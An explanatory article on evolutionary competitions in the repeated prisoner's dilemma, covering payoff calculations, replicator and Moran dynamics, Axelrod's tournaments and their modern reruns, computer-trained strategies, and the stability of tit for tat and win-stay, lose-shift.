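# Evolutionary competitions among learning algorithms: which cooperative strategies survive in repeated games

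## Repeated games, learning rules and selection

An evolutionary competition is a tournament repeated over generations. Entrants play a game against one another and become more or less common according to their payoffs. An entrant can be a simple strategy, a learning algorithm that revises its strategy with experience, or a language model. Researchers use these competitions mostly to study cooperation, asking whether behaviour that helps a partner can spread when an entrant's success depends only on its own payoff. The approach comes from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced into biology in the 1970s by treating payoff as reproductive success. Many people first learned of it through the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

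### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The game has four payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for a player who defects against a cooperator, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for that cooperator. The order T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and many later studies kept these values.

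| A player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 against a cooperator and from 0 to 1 against a defector. In a single round, a player who wants only a high score therefore defects whatever the partner does, and two such players earn 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Most studies also require 2R > T + S. With Axelrod's numbers, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

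The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with two parameters. A cooperator gives up c to give the partner a larger benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Defecting always earns c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, and the ratio b/c measures how much the partner gains for each unit the cooperator gives up. Axelrod's payoffs do not fit this form, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

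### Repetition and the folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds and can react to earlier rounds. In an early experiment, Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated.

In theory, players should not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length. If both know which round is the last, neither risks retaliation by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, defection is also best in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Theorists usually avoid this result by assuming that each round is followed by another with a fixed continuation probability, w. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), or ten when w = 0.9. The same w can also represent patience, because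 the calculation is the same whether a future payoff is discounted because it may never come or because the player values later payoffs less.

Open-ended games make cooperation possible, but they allow many other patterns of play too. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a two-player game any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the payoff the other could hold them to, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma. The players follow some pattern, and anyone who departs from it faces punishment that wipes out the gain. The pattern can be full cooperation, taking turns, or a lopsided arrangement in which one player cooperates much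 more than the other. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Results of this kind are called *folk theorems*, and they imply that open-ended games have too many equilibria for theory alone to predict cooperation. Biologists usually narrow the choice by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that outperforms every rare mutant, but *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this game has none.

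The folk theorem concerns outcomes that could last once players reach them. Whether a population reaches cooperation depends on how new strategies arise and how successful ones spread. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, also argues that the details of the evolutionary process matter, and those details need exact definitions.

### Moves, strategies and learning rules

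A move is a choice to cooperate or defect in one round. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the history of play. A learning rule is a procedure by which a player changes its strategy with experience. For example, a player may defect in this round because its strategy is to defect after the other player defects, and its learning rule may have led it to adopt that strategy because an earlier, more cooperative one earned too little.

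Much of the literature covers only memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Five probabilities of cooperating fully define such a strategy: p₀ for the first move, and p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD for the four possible outcomes of the last round. The first letter is the player's own move and the second is the partner's, so p_CD is the probability that a player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

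| Strategy | p₀ | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat (copy the partner's last move) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move that earned T or R, otherwise change) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learning rule moves a player through this space of five numbers. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) break a learning rule into four parts: where the player's first strategy comes from, how the player generates alternatives, what the player is trying to increase, and which objective takes priority at the moment if there are several. Their selfish learner, for example, starts from a random memory-one strategy. At each learning step, it changes one of the probabilities by at most 0.1 and calculates what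 the new strategy would earn against the partner's current one. It keeps the change if its own payoff would go up, whatever happens to the partner's payoff. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts imitation with reinforcement learning. An imitator copies peers who are doing well, while a reinforcement learner tries out actions, keeps a running score for each, and comes to favour those with high scores. A reinforcement learner doesn't need to know what anyone else earns.

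### How two strategies produce a payoff

When tit for tat plays against always defect, it cooperates in the first round and the defector defects, so tit for tat gets S and the defector gets T. Tit for tat has now cooperated and met defection, and its p_CD is 0, so it defects in the second round. Both players have p_DD = 0, so mutual defection continues until the game ends.

To turn this sequence into an average, the standard method gives the first round the weight 1 − w, the next round (1 − w)w, the one after that (1 − w)w², and so on. The weights add up to 1. The first round therefore counts for 1 − w and everything after it for w:

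- tit for tat earns (1 − w)S + wP
- always defect earns (1 − w)T + wP

With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, tit for tat gets an average of 0.9 per round against a defector, and the defector gets 1.4. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 3 each per round, while two defectors get 1 each.

| Average payoff to the row strategy, w = 0.9 | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
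| Tit for tat | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1 |

Tit for tat scores less than the defector in their match, but a player who faces tit for tat and is choosing between these two strategies gets 3 by playing tit for tat and only 1.4 by defecting. Switching to permanent defection does not raise the player's payoff if the game is long enough that R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) gives this threshold, which is 0.5 for Axelrod's payoffs (an expected length of two rounds) and c/b in the donation game.

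When the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 the sequence of play is random, and the calculation follows the chances of the four outcomes from round to round. Suppose player X uses the probabilities p and player Y uses q. After a round in which X cooperated and Y defected, X cooperates with probability p_CD. Y remembers that same round the other way about, and cooperates with probability q_DC. Both cooperate next with probability p_CD × q_DC. Sixteen such products make up a four-by-four table M of transition probabilities. If v₀ lists the chances of the four outcomes in the first round, X's average payoff is

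π_X = (1 − w) · v₀ · (I − wM)⁻¹ · (R, S, T, P)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the weighted sum from before, written for every memory-one pair at once.

Many studies let the game run forever and include noise, a small chance that a player's intended move is carried out wrongly. In many of his simulations, for example, Nowak keeps every probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999. The first move then has no effect on the long-run average payoff. Without noise, it can matter a lot. Two tit-for-tat players who both start by cooperating earn 3 a round, but if one starts by defecting, they take turns defecting and average 2.5.

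Learning rules can be compared in the same way. McAvoy and colleagues let two learners revise their strategies for n learning steps, average the payoffs over many simulated pairs, and enter the results in a table like the one above, with learning rules in place of strategies. The learning horizon, n, is how many steps a player gets before its learning rule is judged. A rule that does badly after ten steps may do well after a thousand, so the choice of n can determine which rule wins.

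### Three selection procedures

Once every pairing of strategies has a payoff, a selection procedure determines which strategies multiply. Three procedures are common in the field, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes all of them.

**Replicator dynamics** apply to a population so large that chance plays no role. If xᵢ is the share of type i, πᵢ its average payoff and π̄ the average over the whole population, then

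dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

A type's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If a share x of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, then under random pairing and the payoffs in the table above, tit for tat earns 3x + 0.9(1 − x) and defectors earn 1.4x + (1 − x). The two are equal at x = 0.1/1.7, or about 6%. Above that share tit for tat takes over, and below it tit for tat dies out. Neither strategy can therefore invade the other, meaning spread from a few copies in a population of the other type. Tit for tat needs a larger share to grow when games are shorter. At w = 0.6, or two and a half expected rounds, it needs more than half the population. The equation doesn't introduce new types or bring back extinct ones.

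**The Moran process** deals with small populations, where luck matters. At each step one of the N members produces a copy of itself, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a member drawn at random. Fitness mixes a constant background with the payoff from the game:

f = 1 − s + sπ

Here s, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. Payoffs have no effect at s = 0, and fitness equals payoff at s = 1. Fitness must be positive, which limits s in games with negative payoffs such as the donation game; taking f = exp(sπ) removes the limit. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) credits Nowak, Taylor, Fudenberg and Sasaki with this payoff-dependent form of a model originally from population genetics.

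Without mutation one type eventually takes over the whole population, so the natural quantity to compute is the chance that a single newcomer's descendants do so. For a newcomer whose payoff is no different from anyone else's, it is 1/N. In general it is

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1))

where γⱼ is the fitness of a resident divided by the fitness of a newcomer when there are j newcomers. Put one tit-for-tat player among nine defectors, with w = 0.9 and s = 1. It earns 0.9 while the defectors average about 1.04, so the odds are against it at first. Should it happen to reproduce once, though, the two copies have each other to cooperate with, and they already earn more than the defectors. The formula gives it a 17% chance of taking over, against 10% for a neutral newcomer. A single defector among nine tit-for-tat players has a chance of 0.7%. Replicator dynamics would call both populations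 stable. The Moran process, on identical payoffs, shows that one of them is far easier to overturn.

**Payoff-based imitation** replaces birth and death with copying. A player compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and adopts the role model's strategy with a probability that rises with the payoff gap. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats the whole class of such rules. The most common member is the Fermi rule, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) took over from statistical physics:

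probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_model − π_player)))

The parameter β is again an intensity of selection. At β = 0 the player switches with probability 0.5, whatever the payoffs. If a defector earning 1.4 compares itself with a tit-for-tat player earning 3, it switches with probability 0.54 at β = 0.1, 0.83 at β = 1, and almost 1 at β = 10. Unless β is very large, players sometimes copy a strategy that earns less than their own. Nowak's version adds mutation: with a small probability, a player ignores the role model and picks a random strategy.

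Traulsen and Hauert point out that replicator dynamics result if individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to fitness, and also if they imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. The same equation can therefore describe genetic or cultural evolution. But imitation only partly explains how people change their behaviour. Zheng and colleagues report that it explains about 62% of strategic choices in one set of behavioural experiments, and that people often respond to what others do without regard to what others earn. This is a good reason for caution when a simulation is meant to represent a human society, but it matters much less when the aim is to rank programs by payoff.

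Two uses of imitation are easy to confuse. Imitation can be a player's own learning rule for changing strategies within a lifetime, or the selection procedure by which whole learning rules spread through a population.

### Motives, and what "no built-in altruism" means

Biologists distinguish how a behaviour works from why it exists. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* calls the first kind of explanation "proximate" and the second "ultimate". The two are complementary. For example, people eat because they are hungry, and hunger exists because ancestors who felt it left more descendants. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* explains that motives are proximate. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends giving up the phrase "ultimate cause" because some biologists use it for a trait's history and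 others for its adaptive function. "Evolutionary reason" is a plainer name. The ambiguity matters little in a simulated competition, because the run's payoffs record both a trait's history and its advantage.

Proximate prosocial behaviour is helping motivated by regard for others' payoffs or for fairness, whatever selected that regard. The regard can be real even if it exists because of the payoffs it brought to those who had it. A player that helps only because helping brings future returns may make the same moves, and if the two earn the same, selection on payoffs does not separate them. They behave differently in situations where regard for others and concern for one's own payoff would lead to different moves.

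"No built-in altruism" is a condition on the selection procedure. The π in each of the formulas above is the entrant's own payoff from the game, so its fitness does not include the partner's payoff. Suppose a designer instead credited each player in the donation game with half of whatever the partner received. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator would give up 1 and receive a credit of 1.5. Cooperating would then be the better choice even in a single round, and its spread would be unsurprising.

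The condition does not restrict how an entrant works internally. In the framework of McAvoy and colleagues, a learner's objective can be any function of the two players' strategies. A learner can try to maximise its own payoff, maximise the sum of both payoffs, or minimise the gap between them, and one of their learning rules combines the sum with fairness. They connect this to older work in economics that separates objective payoffs, such as money or offspring, from the subjective payoffs that players try to maximise. Only objective payoffs count in selection. A learner that weighs its partner's payoff survives if this raises its own average payoff across the opponents it meets, and it disappears if others exploit it too often.

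"Altruism" has a technical sense in biology that differs from the everyday one. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers an organism's own expected number of offspring and raises that of others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that this requires no intention to help. By that standard, tit for tat is not altruistic in a population of its own kind. It gives something up in every round in which it cooperates, but over the whole game it earns 3 points where a defector in its place would earn 1.4. A player who cooperated on the same terms out of real concern for the partner would be altruistic in the everyday sense but not in the biological one, because it would also earn 3 points.

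## Round-robin tournaments and the make-up of the field

In a round-robin tournament, every entrant plays every other entrant, and its score is its average payoff over all its matches. This produces the table of payoffs that selection would work on, but no entrant multiplies or dies out. Most of the well-known advice on how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from two such tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980.

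### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the game to send in computer programs, and he received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself, and against a program that cooperated at random half the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, two programs that cooperate throughout score 600 points each, and two that defect throughout score 200 each. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport (not the 2015 author), came first with an average of 504 points a match. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 500, and the random program came last with 276.

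Tit for tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it never outscores an opponent and never finishes more than 5 points behind, the margin produced by a single unanswered defection. It lost 230 to 225 to Joss's program, a version of tit for tat that occasionally defects after the opponent cooperates. One such defection starts a run of alternating retaliation, and a second can lock both programs into mutual defection for the rest of the match. Both then score far below 600, so Joss's program loses many more points than it gains by winning.

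The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that were never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on how they did against the rest, especially two programs that Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit for tat earned 597 points against one of these, Downing's program, but six of the other seven nice programs earned between 158 and 309. Friedman's program, which never cooperates again after a single defection, earned 207. That match accounts for 26 of the 31 points by which its average fell below tit for tat's.

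If two or three opponents, the kingmakers, decide the order, a different format may give a different winner. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and had the three group winners play a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, because the finalists were usually nice programs and the kingmakers had been eliminated. Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, which puts tit for tat last. This ranking matters less for evolutionary questions, because selection on payoffs rewards a program for the points it earns, not for beating its partner.

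The code for the first tournament has not survived. The mathematician Vincent Knight (2019), in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament*, rebuilt the programs from Axelrod's descriptions and ran the tournament 500 times. Grofman's program won and tit for tat came eighth. Some of the descriptions are vague, so the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals. Still, the same eight nice programs took the top eight places, in a different order. This supports the finding that nice programs had an advantage in that field, but casts doubt on tit for tat's first place.

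Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which tit for tat also won (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). The 62 entrants could study the first tournament before designing their programs, and the random program brought the field to 63. The payoffs stayed the same, but players no longer knew when a match would end. Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each round, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. He actually drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

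Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning it never defects first, so it avoids unnecessary conflict. It retaliates at once, which makes defecting against it unprofitable. It forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. It is also simple enough for an opponent to work out that cooperating is the best reply. He advised players to avoid envy (aim for a high score, whatever the partner earns), to be nice, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

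### Rerunning the original code

Most of the Fortran code for Axelrod's second tournament survives in a file on a University of Michigan website. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made it run on modern compilers and connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library that Knight started in 2015. The library's *Axelrod Documentation* lists more than 200 ready-made strategies and support for noisy matches, random match lengths and the Moran process. Before the library existed, researchers usually tested a new strategy against a few opponents they had chosen themselves, often reconstructed from incomplete descriptions.

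Many of the original programs make random choices, but Axelrod ran his tournament only once. Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times, using his four published match lengths and a fifth, 156 rounds, which they inferred from the published average. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, which had come third in 1980, won about 31%. Seven other programs won the rest. The top two averaged 2.878 and 2.861 points a round. With other random numbers, Borufsen's program might have won the original tournament.

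Borufsen's program, labelled k42r in the code, mostly plays like tit for tat but has routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative.

The reruns changed the rank of 40 of the 63 programs, usually by one to three places. Among the top programs, Danny Champion's entry, called Champion, fell furthest, from second place to twelfth. Champion cooperates for ten rounds and plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that it cooperates unless the opponent has just defected and has cooperated less than 60% of the time, in which case it defects with some probability. Knight and colleagues found that the program's count of the opponent's cooperative moves did not reset between matches, so one opponent's cooperation could be counted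 as another's. They corrected this bug for their reruns. It is not known whether the bug affected the 1980 result, but it would not have done so if Axelrod ran each match separately.

Across all matches, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. Only programs near the bottom of the ranking cooperated in fewer than half of their rounds. This is unsurprising because the entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. A strategy that cooperates with cooperators and loses little to other programs does well in such a field.

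### Noise and new entrants

Knight and colleagues then changed the tournament, first by adding 1% noise, so that a match of 151 rounds contains about three accidental moves. Tit for tat handles these accidents badly. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each a round. The next accident is equally likely to return them to cooperation or lead them into mutual defection. Over a very long match with rare accidents, they average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from uninterrupted cooperation.

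With noise, the overall cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and the ranking changed a great deal, with some programs from the middle of the original field moving to the top. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time and tit for tat 70%. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, because many of them would have written more forgiving programs if Axelrod had announced that moves could go wrong.

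Knight and colleagues also asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They tried adding every possible group of one, two, three or four strategies from the 209 in the library that had not taken part, without noise.

| Strategies added | Combinations | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's program wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
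| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

Each combination counts once here, and the scores come from 250 repetitions of every match length, so luck matters less than in the 25,000 reruns. The 85% therefore does not mean that a newcomer helps tit for tat. The newcomers themselves won in less than 2% of cases, even when four of them entered. Some of them do far better than tit for tat against other opponents, as the larger tournament below shows, but four newcomers among 67 players barely change whom everyone plays against. In a 2025 blog post with the same title as the paper, Knight concludes that the original field suited tit for tat especially well and that generalising from it is a mistake.

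The rankings changed more when Knight and colleagues entered all 209 library strategies alongside the 63 originals. Computer-optimised strategies took 11 of the top 15 places. Borufsen's strategy, the best of the original entries, came 16th with 2.735 points a round, against 2.802 for the winner. Strategies in this field cooperated 63% of the time. The leaders cooperated with one another and took advantage of weaker players.

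Noise helped some of the old programs in this larger field. The best original entry came fifth at 1% noise and third at 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some entrants had written programs too elaborate for the cooperative field of 1980, with routines that helped only when there were noise and difficult opponents.

### How the trained strategies came about

Harper, Knight and colleagues produced most of the optimised strategies in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They chose several general forms of strategy and had a computer search for good settings for each.

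A **lookup table** gives a move for every situation the player distinguishes. The most successful version is based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two moves. Six moves with two possibilities each make 64 situations, so the search must set 64 entries to "cooperate" or "defect". In a variant, the entries are probabilities. When players remembered only the last round, the search for a table of fixed moves produced a very harsh rule, which was to cooperate after mutual cooperation and otherwise defect.

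A **finite-state machine** has internal states, 16 in one of the best examples. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. A single early defection can therefore change how the machine plays for a long time, even though it doesn't store the whole history. Harper and colleagues also trained a version in which chance affects both the moves and the changes of state.

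A **neural network** receives 17 numbers that describe the match so far, such as the first and most recent moves, how often each player has cooperated, and the round number. It combines them into a decision through one layer of adjustable weights. A layer of five units was enough to produce a strong player.

For most of these forms, Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm. It started with 40 candidates and measured each one's average payoff against the training opponents over many repetitions. It then kept the best 10, filled the other places with mutated and recombined versions, and repeated the cycle for 500 generations. For the tables of probabilities, they used particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move through the space of possible settings towards the best ones found so far. The opponents came from the library, which then contained more than 170 strategies, from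 tit for tat and its relatives to players that always defect.

All the learning took place before the tournament, and a trained player's strategy stays fixed during its matches.

Harper and colleagues entered the results in a tournament of 176 strategies with matches of 200 rounds, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first 11 places. The 64-entry lookup table came first with 2.955 points a round, and tit for tat won none of the tournaments. The strongest players retaliated quickly but never defected first. One of the simpler ones, a memory-one strategy with p_CC = 1, p_CD = 0.52, p_DC = 0 and p_DD = 0.12, shows how they made their extra points. It keeps up mutual cooperation and forgives about half of the defections it suffers, but if it defects and the opponent goes on cooperating, it defects again.

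With 5% noise, the best average score fell to 2.573. DBS, which people had designed for noisy games, won 75% of the repetitions, followed by two strategies that had trained with noise. Both had also done well without noise, while a 16-state machine trained without noise dropped from third place to tenth. Training on the harder, noisy game seems to have produced strategies that perform better across both conditions.

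These victories need some discounting because the trained strategies had already met many of their tournament opponents in training. Knight and colleagues' 272-strategy tournament is a somewhat fairer test because it added the original Fortran programs, and the trained strategies still did best. However, more than three quarters of that field came from the library.

### Why the advice changed

In a later study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) looked for what successful strategies have in common. They drew random fields of 3 to 195 strategies from the library and ran each field through four kinds of tournament, with a fixed or random number of rounds and with or without noise, for a total of 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all four kinds. Glynatsi and colleagues derived five principles from the features of the winners,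 and Knight and colleagues say these principles fit their own large tournament better than Axelrod's rules do.

| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice if there is no noise or if matches are long |
| Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches, be generous when there is noise |
| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
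| | Adapt to the environment, including how much the others cooperate |

Both lists include reciprocity and, for long games without accidents, niceness. They differ on envy and cleverness, largely because the opponents were different. In Axelrod's second tournament, a program that tried to exploit others repeatedly met programs that retaliated. The library contains many players that never respond to their opponents' moves. Harper and colleagues' tournament included five that cooperated at random, at different rates, and seven that repeated a fixed pattern such as cooperate, cooperate, defect. Defecting in every round is the best reply to such players. A strategy that can recognise them and still cooperate with the others will outscore tit for tat, which always cooperates with a steady cooperator.

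Cleverness became more useful for a similar reason. Axelrod's entrants had to guess which strategies they would face, and several wrote programs that made wrong inferences about their opponents. Harper and colleagues could test each candidate thousands of times against the actual opponents and discard it if it made such errors.

Glynatsi and colleagues found that extortionate strategies, which try to get a larger share than every partner they play, rarely reach the top of tournament rankings. They suggest that these strategies fail to establish cooperation with strong opponents.

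The fifth principle rests on the finding that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. More cooperative strategies tended to rank higher in standard tournaments (a correlation of 0.32) and lower in noisy ones (0.30 in the other direction). This principle is harder to use as advice than the other four, because a strategy's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents. Tit for tat ends up near the average because it copies its opponents, but a player who cooperated at random at the average rate would do poorly.

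Axelrod's rules also came from little evidence. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the 2024 study, the first tournament tested only 14 strategies, and the entrants had seen preliminary results. The newer principles rest on far more matches, but the strategies all came from a single library, whose contents depend on what researchers published and volunteers contributed. The principles are good advice for playing against that library, but envy would probably help less in a field with fewer strategies that are easy to exploit.

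### From a ranking to survival

A small example shows how strongly a ranking depends on the entrants. Tit for tat, always cooperate and always defect play a round-robin with Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, and each also plays a copy of itself. Always defect wins because it earns 5 points a round from always cooperate. The example then adds grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects for good.

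| Average payoff per round | Three entrants | With grim trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Grim trigger | | 2.48 |
| Always cooperate | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 2.47 | 2.20 |

The winner is now last, although none of the original three has changed its play.

Selection also changes the field continuously. Under replicator dynamics, with the first three strategies starting at equal shares, defectors at first grow to about 40% of the population at the expense of unconditional cooperators, their main source of points. As these cooperators become rarer, defectors score less than tit for tat and die out, even though they won the three-way tournament, while the other two strategies survive. A round robin doesn't capture this because every opponent counts equally in the score, however badly that opponent is doing.

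Knight's 2019 reconstruction of the first tournament produced a similar result with real entries. He applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs from his reruns, starting with equal shares. The eight nice programs all survived, including tit for tat in eighth place, and the cooperation rate approached 100%. Once the other programs had gone, the eight cooperated with one another and earned the same payoffs. Grofman, which had placed first, no longer had an advantage because its lead had depended on opponents that were now gone.

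The evolutionary algorithm that produced the trained strategies selected candidates by their payoffs against a fixed set of opponents. It did not test whether they could survive in an evolving population, where a successful strategy would mostly meet copies of itself. Harper and colleagues also trained a few strategies to take over a population in a Moran process. Two of these developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies can recognise each other. Neither reached the top 15 by score in the round robin.

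## What happens when strategies reproduce and mutate

In an evolving population, every new strategy starts out rare. A cooperative strategy therefore has to establish itself among defectors and then resist invasion by later mutants. Tit for tat can establish itself under fairly mild conditions but is poor at resisting invasion.

### Tit for tat among defectors

In the donation game, with continuation probability w, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

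| Payoff to the row strategy | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | b − c | −(1 − w)c |
| Always defect | (1 − w)b | 0 |

Tit for tat resists invasion by defectors if w, the chance of another round, exceeds c/b, the threshold given earlier. With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed one third.

Invading a population of defectors is harder. If tit for tat has a share x of the population and players meet at random, a tit-for-tat player earns x(b − c) − (1 − x)(1 − w)c and a defector earns x(1 − w)b. The two are equal at

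x = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c))

and tit for tat spreads only above that share. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is about 5.6% at w = 0.9 and 50% at w = 0.5. In short games, the points lost in the first round are a large part of the total, and there are few later rounds in which to earn them back.

Random meeting puts the newcomers at a disadvantage. If a handful of tit-for-tat players live close together and play 5% of their matches with one another, however rare they are in the population, their average payoff at w = 0.9 is 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.005. This is small, but the defectors around them earn practically nothing, so the cluster grows.

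### Noise and forgiveness

Once tit for tat is common, mistakes lower its average score against its own kind to 2.25 a round under Axelrod's payoffs. An unconditional cooperator earns almost 3 against tit for tat, because when it defects by accident, its partner retaliates once and then returns to cooperating. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperation in a noisy tit-for-tat population, but defectors easily exploit a population of unconditional cooperators.

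**Generous tit for tat** always returns cooperation but forgives a defection with probability q, so p_CC = p_DC = 1 and p_CD = p_DD = q. If q is too high, defection becomes profitable. We can find the limit by considering two ways to exploit a generous player, using Axelrod's payoffs and a match so long that its ending doesn't matter.

- The exploiter defects once and then cooperates again. It gains T − R = 2 in that round. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the exploiter R − S = 3. The defection pays if 2 > 3(1 − q), so q must not exceed 1/3.
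- The exploiter defects in every round. It then averages qT + (1 − q)P = 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 if q exceeds 1/2.

The limit on forgiveness is tighter against an occasional defector, so a generous player can forgive at most a third of defections, and must forgive slightly fewer for defecting to lower the exploiter's payoff. In the donation game, the two limits are both 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. At a forgiveness rate of one third, a single mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before both players cooperate again.

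**Win-stay, lose-shift** repairs mistakes faster and without any randomness, because each player also takes its own last move into account.

| Round | Player who made the mistake | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | Defects, earns 5 | Cooperates, earns 0 |
| Next round | Repeats a successful move: defects, earns 1 | Changes an unsuccessful move: defects, earns 1 |
| Round after that | Changes: cooperates, earns 3 | Changes: cooperates, earns 3 |

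Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps out unconditional cooperators. If a player using the rule defects by accident and the partner goes on cooperating, the player earns 5 per round and keeps defecting until the next mistake. An unconditional cooperator averages only 1.5 against such players, who earn nearly 3 with one another. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund simulated mixed populations of probabilistic strategies with mutation and selection. They were surprised that this rule, which they called Pavlov, did better than tit for tat.

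Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against permanent defectors. After mutual defection it tries cooperation, gets 0, goes back to defecting, gets 1, and tries again. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift players earns against the other. With Axelrod's payoffs the strategy is therefore only borderline stable, and small changes to the set-up give the defector an advantage. If w = 0.9, the defector averages 3.11, because the first 5 comes before the first 1. If the match is endless but 1% of moves go wrong, the defector averages 2.99, while win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.95 with each other.

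In general, the strategy needs 2R > T + P, which in the donation game means b > 2c. Under that condition, it is a strict Nash equilibrium among the standard memory-one strategies compared in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012), so a player who switches to any of the others does worse. A slightly more cautious version also works under Axelrod's payoffs. It returns to cooperation after only 90% of mutual defections, which lowers a permanent defector's average payoff to 2.89.

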